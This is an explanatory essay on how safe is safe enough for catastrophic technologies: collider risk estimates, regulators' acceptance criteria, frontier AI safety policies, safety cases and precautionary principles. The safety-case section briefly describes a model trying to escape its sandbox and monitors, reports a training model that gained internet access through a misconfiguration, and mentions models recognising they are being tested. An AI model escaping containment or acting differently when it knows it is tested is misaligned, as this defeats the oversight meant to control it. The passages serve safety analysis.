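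In a note added in 2015, Kent guesses at how the panel went wrong. On the panel's assumptions, if the collider were almost certain to destroy the Earth, cosmic rays would have made at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, which it could hardly have survived. But if the risk from the collider were 1 in 10,000, the expected number would be only one, and the Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving. Its survival is therefore overwhelming evidence against near-certain disaster but very weak evidence against a risk of 1 in 10,000.

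Kent suggests judging an upper limit on a risk by asking whether we would go ahead if the risk were that high. A risk of 1 in 50 million sounds negligible to an individual, but with six billion people at stake it means 120 expected deaths. Kent thinks nobody would have authorised RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. Álvaro De Rújula, one of the physicists behind that limit, called it "absurd" to multiply the limit by the world's population. The multiplication is a fair test of the claim that the limit alone was enough, though it would be wrong to treat 120 as a forecast, since the real risk could be zero.

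### The chance that the argument is wrong

Each of these limits also depends on the argument behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a report can give only the probability of a catastrophe if its own reasoning is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. The probability that matters is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

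Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Its argument looks solid, so we give it a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, we put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000. The chance that the argument is sound and the catastrophe still happens is just under one in a billion, and the chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure.

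| Risk claimed in the report | Chance the argument is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10^40 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | About 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 10 |

*The first row is the example of Ord and colleagues. The others vary its numbers.*

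The second row is realistic. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano once said in a talk that the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the more powerful machine at CERN near Geneva, was below 1 in 10^40. Nobody can be that sure that an argument is sound. The correction makes almost no difference in the last row, so the problem is specific to very small claimed risks.

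A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is, if anything, optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, but physics may have a lower error rate than medicine.

Ord and colleagues distinguish three places where an argument can fail:

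- **The theory.** In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old. He did not know about radioactivity, which supplies extra heat.
- **The model.** In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the general physics but had left out a reaction involving lithium-7.
- **The calculation.** In 1999, NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

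The argument is sound only if all three parts are sound, so even small chances of error add up. The strangelet analysis by Dar and colleagues has about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed, which is far larger than the risk it is meant to rule out.

The panel that reviewed RHIC's safety ignored observation selection, as Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out after the collider had been running for five years. The panel's evidence against vacuum decay was that about 10^47 similar collisions had already happened in the part of the universe that could have affected us. But vacuum decay would kill everyone without warning, so anyone alive to check will find that it hasn't happened.

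Tegmark and Bostrom proposed a solution based on when Earth formed. If such catastrophes were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before the catastrophes had destroyed much of space. Earth formed fairly late, about 9 billion years after the Big Bang, so they concluded that these events strike any given place less than once in a billion years. Since the Brookhaven report suggested that natural collisions were at least 1,000 times as likely as accelerators to trigger a disaster, they put the risk from accelerators below 1 in a trillion a year.

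In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, Kent replied that a planet's formation date is not evidence about most of these dangers. An asteroid cannot destroy a planet that does not exist yet, so planets that formed early and late have the same chance of surviving any given number of years. This objection seems weaker against vacuum decay, which would destroy a region of space whether or not it contained planets. Kent also noted that, on the Brookhaven report's most cautious assumptions, the factor of 1,000 drops to 10, which alone would raise the limit to 1 in 10 billion a year.

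### What makes a safety argument more trustworthy

A second, independent argument helps most. If each argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, both are flawed only 1 time in a million. If the risk of disaster is 1 in 1,000 when every argument is flawed, argument error adds one in a million to the total risk with one argument, but only one in a billion with two.

The later safety work on the LHC used this approach. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, expected any tiny black hole to evaporate almost at once, and also cited the survival of very dense stars. Ord and colleagues describe a related study that makes three arguments for safety. Several theories predict that the black holes would evaporate. If they did not, they would probably be unable to shed their electric charge, and cosmic rays would then have made dangerous ones already.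 If both arguments failed, black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see. Evidence from nearby planets and distant stars also avoids much of the observation-selection problem, since people could have survived the destruction of those bodies.

Arguments can have a common cause of failure, just as barriers can. Kent observes that the theoretical and observational cases for RHIC's safety were not independent, because the limits from cosmic rays also relied on theory. If two arguments share 5% of their flaws, both are flawed about 1 time in 20,000, and argument error adds about 1 in 20 million to the risk, compared with 1 in a billion if their flaws were independent.

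Other people can also repeat the calculations, which catches arithmetic errors but not a mistake in a theory that everyone uses. Where a model also predicts smaller and more common accidents, researchers can compare those predictions with what happens. Ord and colleagues recommend splitting the experts into two teams that repeatedly criticise each other's work, one assessing the risk and the other trying to show that the danger is real. Kent's *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000) also called for a devil's advocate, since even a one-in-a-million chance of error is alarmingly high when the Earth could be destroyed. He wanted the risks studied well before an experiment, involving experts who had no stake in it.

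A smaller risk estimate in the report doesn't help, as the second row of the table shows. Cautious inputs don't protect against a wrong model either. More years of safe operation provide little evidence about the risk of a disaster that nobody could survive to record.

The hardest number to estimate is the risk if the safety argument is flawed. Choosing 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in a million changes the answer in the table by a factor of 500, and neither figure comes from data. A flaw in a safety argument is not evidence of danger. Jaffe and colleagues pointed out that the assumptions that would invalidate their limits from cosmic rays would not make a dangerous strangelet any more likely. An estimate of 1 in 1,000 for an event with no known mechanism needs a justification, just as an estimate of 1 in a billion does.

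Without such a requirement, the formula could seem to rule out every action, including dropping a pencil. Ord and colleagues reply that a pencil has no plausible way to destroy the world, so dropping it is no more likely to do so than holding on to it. They also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there were a 90% chance that their method was wrong and the report's estimate of one in a billion was right, the remaining 10% would raise the overall risk to about one in 10 million.

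Where a plausible mechanism exists, decision-makers may have to act on rough probabilities. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares warnings about AI with those of the engineers who opposed the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. The engineers feared that cold weather would stiffen the rubber seals in the booster rockets, and they had evidence of seal damage from earlier flights that had returned safely. Like the people warning about AI, they had no large statistical trials to support their case. The shuttle broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

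## How safe is safe enough

To decide whether to allow a hazardous activity, regulators compare its risk with an acceptance criterion, the level of risk above which the activity may not go ahead. The criteria for ordinary industries are thousands of times stricter than the break-even probabilities in Jones's growth models, although both are presented as sensible ways to weigh danger.

### How industries set their limits

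The US Federal Aviation Administration, in its guidance on aircraft systems (AC 25.1309-1B, 2024), expects any failure that would destroy an airliner to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. The number comes from the accident record, not from a calculation of how much danger the benefits of flying could justify. Serious accidents once happened about once in a million flight hours, and faulty systems caused roughly a tenth of them. Engineers wanted new aircraft to do no worse, so they allowed one such accident in 10 million hours. They assumed an aircraft has about 100 ways to fail catastrophically and divided the allowance among them.

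The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) based its 1986 safety goals on a comparison with everyday dangers. Under these goals, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a neighbour's risk of sudden death from all other accidents. The NRC puts the risk from other accidents at about 1 in 2,000 a year, so the goal for reactor accidents is about 1 in 2 million a year. Because deaths among neighbours are hard to predict, the NRC also uses two simpler benchmarks. Severe damage to a reactor's core should happen no more than once in 10,000 years, and a large early release of radioactivity no more than once in 100,000 years.

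Crewed spaceflight is far more dangerous, though astronauts know the risk and volunteer. Former ExxonMobil engineer Joe Rogero writes in his essay for MIRI that NASA accepts a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew per mission, and that the actual failure rate of crewed launches is closer to 1%.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) makes the same allowance for choice. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), it sets the limit on an individual's yearly risk of death at 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. It regards a risk below 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable.

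Between the upper limit and the broadly acceptable level, British law requires operators to make the risk as low as reasonably practicable, a rule known as ALARP. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal held that an employer may leave out a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

Suppose a chemical plant has a 1 in 20,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 100 people. Over 40 years, the expected loss is 0.2 deaths. If a life is worth £2 million, removing the risk is worth £400,000, and a barrier that cost more would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. HSE guidance allows for a factor of up to 10 when the risk to the public is high. With a factor of 10, the operator would have to install the barrier unless it cost more than £4 million.

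### Larger accidents have to be rarer

Limits on individual risk do not distinguish a hundred separate deaths from one accident that kills a hundred people. Regulators therefore also use curves that show, for each number of deaths N, the highest acceptable yearly frequency F of accidents that kill at least that many people.

The HSE gives one point on such a curve when it says that an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people should happen no more than once in 5,000 years. Analysts commonly extend this to a line, F = 0.01/N, on which accidents that kill ten times as many people must be ten times as rare. The Netherlands has used a steeper line for hazardous sites, F = 0.001/N², on which they must be a hundred times as rare.

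| Deaths | British line, highest yearly frequency | Dutch line, highest yearly frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 5,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 25 billion |
| 8 billion | 1 in 800 billion | 1 in 6 × 10^22 |

*The last row extends both lines far beyond their intended use.*

If the British line is extended to extinction, it allows an activity to carry an existential hazard of at most about 1 in 800 billion a year. The Dutch limit is 80 billion times lower, although the two limits differ by a factor of only 500 at 50 deaths. Accidents at chemical plants can't show which line's slope is right for extinction.

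The individual limit gives a third answer. Extinction would kill everyone, so each person's yearly risk of dying in it equals the yearly risk of extinction, and the HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public would also be the limit for extinction. That would use up the whole risk budget for a 99% chance of surviving the century and would mean 800,000 expected deaths a year. An individual limit works for a chemical plant because few people live close to it, and it was never meant to permit exposing everyone at once.

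Even a limit of 1 in 800 billion may be too lenient for someone who holds the impersonal view, because it counts only the eight billion people who would die. But nobody could verify that a technology meets this limit, since the chance of a mistake in any safety argument is far higher. The limit is also much stricter for one technology than the natural risk of extinction, whose upper estimate of 1 in 870,000 a year is about 900,000 times higher. The extended curve gives a good reason to want an extremely low risk, but it doesn't provide a limit that anyone could enforce.

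### AI on an industrial risk matrix

In a December 2025 essay, Rogero compares AI with the risks he used to assess in oil and gas. Engineers there sort risks on a matrix, a grid of likelihood against severity. They often have hundreds of risks to compare, so they round each likelihood to the nearest power of ten. Rogero's examples, which are real risks with made-up probabilities, range from a valve that scalds a worker, at 1 in 10 a year, to a gas leak that poisons an operator, at 1 in 10,000.

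A company may tolerate a fairly high risk for a while if it monitors the equipment and schedules repairs, but it may shut down a whole plant over the worst risks. According to Rogero, the highest yearly risk that the industry routinely accepts from a single source is very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of one death, similar to an average American's chance of dying in a car crash.

He places AI on the matrix using the worst credible outcome, human extinction, and a likelihood of 5% to 10%, the median estimate from a 2023 survey of AI experts. He thinks the true likelihood is extremely high, but uses the survey because he needs only the right order of magnitude. The result is so far outside the usual range that he has to imagine a larger matrix. He concludes that a mature industry facing such a risk would halt operations at once, while its most senior experts worked until their estimates converged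 on a much lower chance of catastrophe.

Rogero gives several reasons not to take the comparison at face value. The survey figure is the total risk from a whole field, while a matrix shows the yearly risk of one project. The comparison also ignores the benefits of AI that does what people intend, and the future people whose lives AI might improve or prevent.

The first caveat matters less than one might expect. A total risk of 5% to 10%, spread evenly over 20 years, would be 0.26% to 0.53% a year. Divided equally among ten developers, that would be between 1 in 3,900 and 1 in 1,900 a year for each, which is still higher than the risk a refinery accepts for a single death.

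The caveat about benefits is much more serious, because in Jones's models benefits can change the answer completely. The survey is also weak evidence. A refinery would not accept a poll of its engineers as a pump's failure rate, and the survey asked about permanent and severe disempowerment as well as extinction. But even if the estimate were a hundred times too high, the risk would be 0.05%, about 170 times the three in a million attributed to Compton, which Rogero uses as his standard.

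He also estimates how much risk would remain after a serious effort to reduce it. He guesses that an international ban on superintelligence would cut the risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and a massive investment in alignment research by a further factor of 10. Together, these would reduce a 5% risk to between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 20,000. He does not think humanity can reach Compton's level, but he considers this range far better than the present situation. When he wrote, he knew of no major AI company that had published a concrete estimate of the risk remaining after its own precautions.

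### A few in a million or a few in a hundred

The engineering tradition and the growth models give very different limits for the same gamble.

| Basis of the limit | Highest acceptable one-off risk of extinction |
|---|---|
| Compton's reported figure | 0.0003% |
| Bostrom's estimate of 10^18 future years of life on Earth | 0.001% |
| Jones, 10% growth, γ = 3 | 1.9% |
| Jones, 10% growth, γ = 2 | 4.9% |
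| Jones, 10% growth, γ = 1.01 | 35% |
| Jones, 10% growth and death rate halved, γ = 2 | 29% |
| Bostrom's go/no-go model, people now alive | 97% |

Jones's limits for growth alone, from about 2% to 35%, are between 6,000 and 120,000 times Compton's figure of three in a million. The HSE's broadly acceptable level isn't directly comparable because it is a yearly risk of individual death, but three years at that level would expose a person to the same total risk as Compton's figure.

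One reason for the gap is that industries repeat their activities. About 95 reactors operate in the United States. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of severe core damage per year, there would be about one such accident per century on average. If the chance were 4.9%, there would be between four and five per year. Jones's threshold is for a gamble that society takes once, and a society that expects to face many such gambles needs a much lower limit on each.

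Consent explains a smaller part. The HSE's limit is ten times stricter for the public than for workers, and almost nobody exposed to a dangerous AI would have chosen to be.

Most of the remaining difference between Jones's limits and the regulators' comes from how they treat benefits. In Jones's approach, the benefit determines the limit. Regulators do weigh the cost of a safety measure, but they don't raise the limit for a reactor when its electricity is especially valuable. They seldom need to, because other power stations can usually supply it.

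His method would also give a limit as low as Compton's if the benefit were small enough. If a year of life is worth six years' consumption, a three in a million risk of losing a year is equivalent to losing 18 millionths of a year's consumption, or about 70 cents for an American who consumes $40,000 a year. If living standards would otherwise stay the same, that person should accept Compton's risk in return for a permanent gain of just over 70 cents a year. A technology that multiplied incomes would justify a far larger risk.

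### When the gap closes and when it widens

The gap closes if people do not discount the future and the technology brings wealth but not longer lives. Let r be the rate at which the total weight on each successive year's welfare shrinks. In Jones's model with γ = 2 and infinite consumption, the break-even probability falls to three in a million when r is about 0.00004% a year. At that rate, the future has a weighted length of about 2.4 million years, and ordinary growth would make people rich for nearly all of it.

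But r cannot fall that low if civilisation is unlikely to last. If the background risk of existential catastrophe stayed at 0.1% a year forever, with or without the AI, r would be at least 0.1% even for someone who did not otherwise discount the future. The break-even probability would then be about 0.7%, still more than 2,000 times Compton's figure.

The gap widens when the technology extends lives. Jones's threshold can then rise above 90% if people discount the future less and the population keeps growing. The gap is also wider for people who are less risk averse, and it would widen further if the technology removed other existential hazards.

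An engineer's best objection to the growth models is that launching brings a real gain only if the risk is well below the break-even probability. If the only options are launching and never launching, a developer can also proceed at a 4% risk when a cheap precaution would reduce it to 3%, which the ALARP rule would forbid. At $10 million a life, cutting everyone's risk by one percentage point is worth about $34 trillion to the US population alone, and the rule would require a precaution even if it cost considerably more than that. Jones's own spending model supports the objection, since under it large spending on safety is justified even at risks far below his thresholds.

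An economist can reply that criteria that leave out benefits also leave out the people who die when society refuses a technology. Suppose a technology has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing extinction but would otherwise prevent a tenth of the world's 62 million deaths a year. It would fail Compton's test, even though it would save about 6 million lives in its first year against an expected loss of 80,000 lives among people now alive. This argument is strong on the person-affecting view. On the impersonal view, with Bostrom's figure of 10^16 future lives, the expected loss is 100 billion lives, and refusing the technology looks sensible again.

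The economist is right that no single limit can suit every benefit, and the engineer is right that being below a limit is not enough. A regulator could combine the two approaches, using the break-even probability to rule out the worst gambles and requiring developers to reduce the remaining risk as far as they reasonably can.

### What AI developers use instead of a number

AI companies talk about acceptable risk but have not agreed on what level is acceptable. METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI systems, introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve of these policies and describes their purpose as keeping risks "at an acceptable level".

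In practice, the companies mostly rely on capability thresholds, which trigger precautions once a model can do something dangerous. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model that reaches a "High" threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. At the "Critical" threshold, the same requirement also applies during development. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (August 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its rules.

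A capability threshold determines when to add safeguards, but not how often they are allowed to fail. A similar rule at a refinery might require an emergency valve on every large tank without limiting how often the valve may stick.

A risk threshold would fill that gap by limiting the harm itself. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung give the example of a rule that an AI system must not raise the likelihood of a certain amount of cybercrime damage by more than a stated number of percentage points. They consider such thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but harder to apply, because estimates of AI risk are unreliable. They advise using risk thresholds to choose capability thresholds, then basing most decisions on those.

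Better estimates could come from probabilistic risk assessment, the method behind the fault trees for nuclear war. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), by Wisakanto and colleagues, including Rogero, describes a version in which assessors trace how a system's abilities could lead to harm, place each path in a band of likelihood and severity, and record their evidence and assumptions. With broad bands, a developer might be able to distinguish a risk of 5% from one of three in a million, but could not tell whether a risk was just above or just below Jones's 4.9%.

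Proposed legislation has also begun to specify how much harm is too much. Anthropic drafted a bill to let the US government block some AI models, according to a Politico report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The government could block a model that posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The HSE's rule also starts at 50 deaths, but it adds a frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year. Because the bill uses the word "imminent" instead of a frequency, officials would have to decide how likely the harm has to be.

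### Safety cases

A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers use safety cases to explain their decisions about developing and deploying AI. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, say the argument should show that a system is "acceptably safe" in a given context. Someone has to decide what is acceptable before anyone can judge whether the argument succeeds.

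Suppose a company wants to show that a training run has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a disaster. It might argue that the model has at most a 1 in 10 chance of trying to escape, that its sandbox (the isolated environment it runs in) would fail at most 1 time in 100, and that the monitors would fail to stop an escaped model at most 1 time in 100. The product is 1 in 100,000. The company would need evidence for each claim, such as 300 realistic escape attempts that all failed to support the claim about the sandbox. It would also have to show that no single fault could disable both the sandbox and the monitors.

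In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a post of 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power is difficult, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

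Under the guidelines described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating, attack their own sandboxes to find weaknesses, and keep records that nobody can alter. They should also track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set the levels of such awareness that would block further progress. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to deployment.

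According to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, several senior managers should review each safety case, and any one of them should be able to veto the training run. The run should stop automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time. A veto protects against one overconfident manager, but less well if all the managers rely on the same evidence or face the same pressure to release a model.

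By 18 November, OpenAI had gone further. It says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. It uses several layers of protection because it concluded that sandboxing alone cannot reliably contain a highly capable model.

Experience supports that conclusion. IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that on 20 September a model in training got limited internet access through a misconfigured part of the network. OpenAI has since built a system that can stop its research models' output within 35 seconds of an order. This adds a useful barrier if somebody notices the danger, but the system's speed does not show how often the monitors would miss that danger.

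In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, argues that the risk from AI depends on how developers build and test their systems, and on how societies govern them. He rejects the idea that the risk is fixed and that society must either accept or refuse it. His position is close to the engineer's view, and it is a fair criticism of any calculation that treats the risk as given. His proposals for legislation include safety thresholds that companies would have to meet before advancing their models further, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

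Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. The phrase is also too vague to test. A 1% risk of extinction would be very small by the standards of Bostrom's go/no-go model, but it is more than 3,000 times the risk Compton reportedly would have accepted.

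## Arguments for refusing or postponing the gamble

An acceptance criterion allows a developer who meets it to go ahead, even if a failure would end civilisation. Some philosophers and scientists argue that society should instead refuse certain gambles however small the chance of failure, or at least until somebody has shown that they are safe.

### Jonas's rule against wagering humanity

The most uncompromising argument comes from the philosopher Hans Jonas, in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, which appeared in German in 1979 and in English in 1984. In an earlier essay, *Technology and Responsibility*, he had observed that older ethical systems took the human condition as fixed and assumed that people's actions had a narrow reach. Modern technology lets one generation endanger all later ones, so he thought ethics needed a new rule. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

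1. Almost everything people do puts someone else's interests at risk, so nobody could live by a rule against all such risks.
2. A person may stake everything that others have only to avert the worst evil, never to win the greatest good, because people can live without the greatest good but not with the worst evil.
3. Most new technology aims to improve lives that are already bearable.
4. One person may perhaps have a right to choose death, but humanity has a duty to go on existing.

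He concludes that nobody may ever make humanity's existence, or its essential nature, a stake in a wager.

Jonas's argument depends mainly on the duty to go on existing. Bertrand (2019), in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, traces this duty to Jonas's philosophy of biology. Jonas took living things' striving to stay alive as a sign that existence is good in itself, and held that humans, whose powers now threaten life, must protect it. Bertrand thinks Jonas never really justified this without religion. Someone who holds the impersonal view can oppose most such wagers without the duty, but only because the stakes are so large. On that view, a large enough benefit could justify the wager, which Jonas denies.

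Jonas also thought that when forecasts disagree, decision-makers should act on the one that predicts disaster, even if the hopeful one is equally well supported. Critics can reply that many past warnings proved wrong. Jonas's answer, quoted in Claremont Review of Books' *Technology, Philosophy, and Faith*, is that "the prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming". That is a fair defence of the people who give warnings, but it also means that if no disaster follows, we cannot tell from that alone whether the precaution was necessary.

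*Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, a workshop draft (Rendall 2017), defends the rule on the grounds that following it leads to better results. Rendall thinks people should rule out apocalyptic gambles instead of calculating each time, so that nobody takes such gambles lightly. He would limit the rule to a few dangers with a well-understood cause, such as thermonuclear war, whereas Jonas himself applied it more widely, even to nuclear reactors. Rendall's version is easier to accept, but it is no longer absolute, because anyone who could show that the rule led to worse results would have a reason to break it.

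### Giving up a line of research

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, proposed a more specific kind of restraint in his article *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000). He was worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products, unlike bombs, might copy themselves. A small group might also be able to build them with knowledge alone, without rare materials or large factories. Joy doubted that defences would keep up and concluded that people should stop pursuing certain kinds of knowledge. As a precedent, he cited the United States' decision to give up biological weapons, weapons that others could easily have copied once someone had developed them.

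The main objection is that the same knowledge often has good uses. Genetic techniques that could make a virus more dangerous can also help make a vaccine. The inventor Ray Kurzweil accepted that people should give up some narrow projects, such as machines that can copy themselves in the wild, but not whole fields.

Suppose a field of research saves 100,000 lives a year and carries a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of killing all eight billion people. The expected loss is 80,000 lives a year. Suppose also that a tenth of the projects create nine-tenths of the danger and a tenth of the benefit.

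| Policy | Lives saved per year | Expected deaths per year | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow everything | 100,000 | 80,000 | 20,000 |
| Give up the most dangerous tenth | 90,000 | 8,000 | 82,000 |
| Give up the whole field | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*An invented example that counts only people now alive.*

Narrow restraint is by far the best policy if researchers can identify the dangerous projects before doing them. Joy's broader proposal makes more sense if they can't. Either policy also has to work even when rivals are tempted to continue the research.

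### Gambles that end in ruin

*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) bases its case for restraint on the mathematics of ruin, a loss from which there is no recovery. A gambler who stakes everything on each round, with a 90% chance of doubling the money and a 10% chance of losing it all, makes an average gain of 80% per round. After 20 rounds, the average winnings are about 127,000 times the original stake, but the gambler has only a 12% chance of having any money left. The average is so high because the few gamblers who never lose would be enormously rich.

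Their argument has three premises:

1. Anyone who accepts a small chance of ruin because it is small has the same reason to accept the next one.
2. A society that keeps accepting such chances will eventually be ruined.
3. The harm from ruin lasts for ever and is therefore infinite, so no finite benefit can outweigh it.

They conclude that society should avoid any action with a genuine risk of global ruin, whatever its benefits.

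Taleb and colleagues apply the precautionary principle only to harm that can spread through a whole system. They exclude small-scale nuclear power because an accident would do mostly local damage, which people can weigh against the benefits. In their view, the principle does cover genetically modified crops, because the plants can breed with wild relatives and nobody could then remove the new genes. *Nassim Taleb, The Precautionary Principle, and GMOs* (2014), a blog post, calls the argument mathematically rigorous but too absolute, and biologically naive. Anyone who thinks a modified crop could do only limited damage would weigh its risks against its benefits, as Taleb and colleagues do for small-scale nuclear power, so the decision to classify a danger as global matters more than the mathematics that follows.

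The second premise fails if the hazard falls fast enough over time, as in the earlier survival calculations. A society could also accept a few small risks and then stop. The first premise is still a good reason for a single risk budget covering all the gambles.

The claim about infinite harm is more problematic. The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal used similar reasoning when he argued that any chance of an infinite reward in heaven made belief in God the best bet. Philosophers have replied that any action might somehow lead to heaven, so every action has the same infinite expected value. Rendall similarly argues that burning more fossil fuel might cause an infinite loss, but cutting emissions might conceivably cause a depression, the rise of militarist governments and a nuclear war. If both losses are infinite, we can't calculate which policy is safer. If they are enormous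 but finite, probabilities and benefits matter again.

Taleb and colleagues are more persuasive when they argue that greater uncertainty usually makes ruin more likely. Scepticism about a model is therefore a poor reason to ignore its warnings, though people often treat it as one. If a system fails only when some effect is at least three standard deviations larger than expected, the chance of failure on a normal distribution is about 0.13%. If the true spread is 50% larger, the failure point is only two standard deviations away and the chance rises to 2.3%. The wider spread also makes unexpectedly good results more likely, but a society that has been wiped out cannot benefit from them.

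### Weak and strong precaution

People use the term "precautionary principle" for very different rules. The 1992 Rio Declaration contains a weak version, which says that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Supporters of cost-benefit analysis can accept this version because it covers only cost-effective measures.

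The strong version of the precautionary principle, which Taleb and colleagues defend, forbids any action suspected of threatening severe public harm until the people proposing it show with scientific near-certainty that it is safe. Suppose a laboratory wants to make a virus spread more easily, and nobody knows how likely an escape is. Under the weak version, a regulator could require better filters and training without waiting for proof of danger, but the strong version would keep the laboratory from starting until it had shown that the experiment was safe.

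*The Price of Precaution* (Munthe, 2015) proposes a requirement between the two, under which society has reason to prevent an activity that may cause great harm "unless it has been shown not to impose too serious risks". Munthe points out that someone still has to define "great harm", "too serious" and "shown". An acceptance criterion would define "too serious" and a standard of evidence would define "shown", which brings his version close to the reliability view.

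### When the worst case should decide

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), looked for conditions under which people should choose by comparing only the worst outcomes. This rule, called maximin, selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It is absurd as a general policy, since it would stop someone from crossing the road to collect a fortune. Gardiner borrowed three conditions from the philosopher John Rawls and added a fourth:

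- People have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- They care relatively little about any gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes they could not accept.
- The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

A proposed experiment with a dangerous virus might meet all four conditions if other research could provide most of the same knowledge. The worry that the RHIC collider could cause a disaster by producing strangelets arguably fails the condition that the threat be realistic, because physicists had good reasons to think such a disaster impossible.

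Advanced AI is harder to classify. A healthy person with a comfortable life might care little about the extra gains, but someone with a fatal disease cares a great deal about a possible cure. The argument for caution also requires that the cautious option guarantee an acceptable result, which it does not do for the dying patient.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein criticizes strong precaution but accepts worst-case reasoning in a limited set of cases. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he defends an "anti-catastrophe principle" for potentially catastrophic dangers to which people can't assign probabilities. He insists that they also consider what the precaution costs and whether it creates dangers of its own. He thinks people should usually take a cheap measure that would remove the worst outcome, but if the measure would cause great hardship, they need to weigh that hardship against the danger.

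### The dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman reached a precautionary conclusion using cost-benefit analysis. His 2009 "dismal theorem", which he applied to climate change, depends on how little people know about extreme outcomes and how bad those outcomes could be.

If outcomes follow a bell curve and people know its exact spread, the chance of a result at least six standard deviations above the average is about 1 in a billion. If they have to estimate the spread from ten observations, the chance is roughly 1 in 10,000, because the true spread might be much wider than the estimate. Statisticians call this second distribution fat-tailed.

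Welfare losses can also grow without limit as people get poorer. In Jones's model with γ = 2, a year's welfare is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's average. Welfare is 6 at today's average, −3 at a tenth of it, and −93 at a hundredth.

| Consumption falls to | Loss of welfare | Chance with a fat tail | Expected loss | Chance with a thinner tail | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
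| A tenth | 9 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.009 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.009 |
| A hundredth | 99 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0099 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 |
| A thousandth | 999 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00999 | 1 in 10 million | 0.0001 |

*An illustration of the theorem with invented probabilities.*

With the fat tail, each further row adds about 0.01 to the expected loss, and because the rows never end, the total is infinite. With the thinner tail, the total stays at about 0.01. In Weitzman's version, the amount people should give up now to secure one more unit of future consumption grows without limit.

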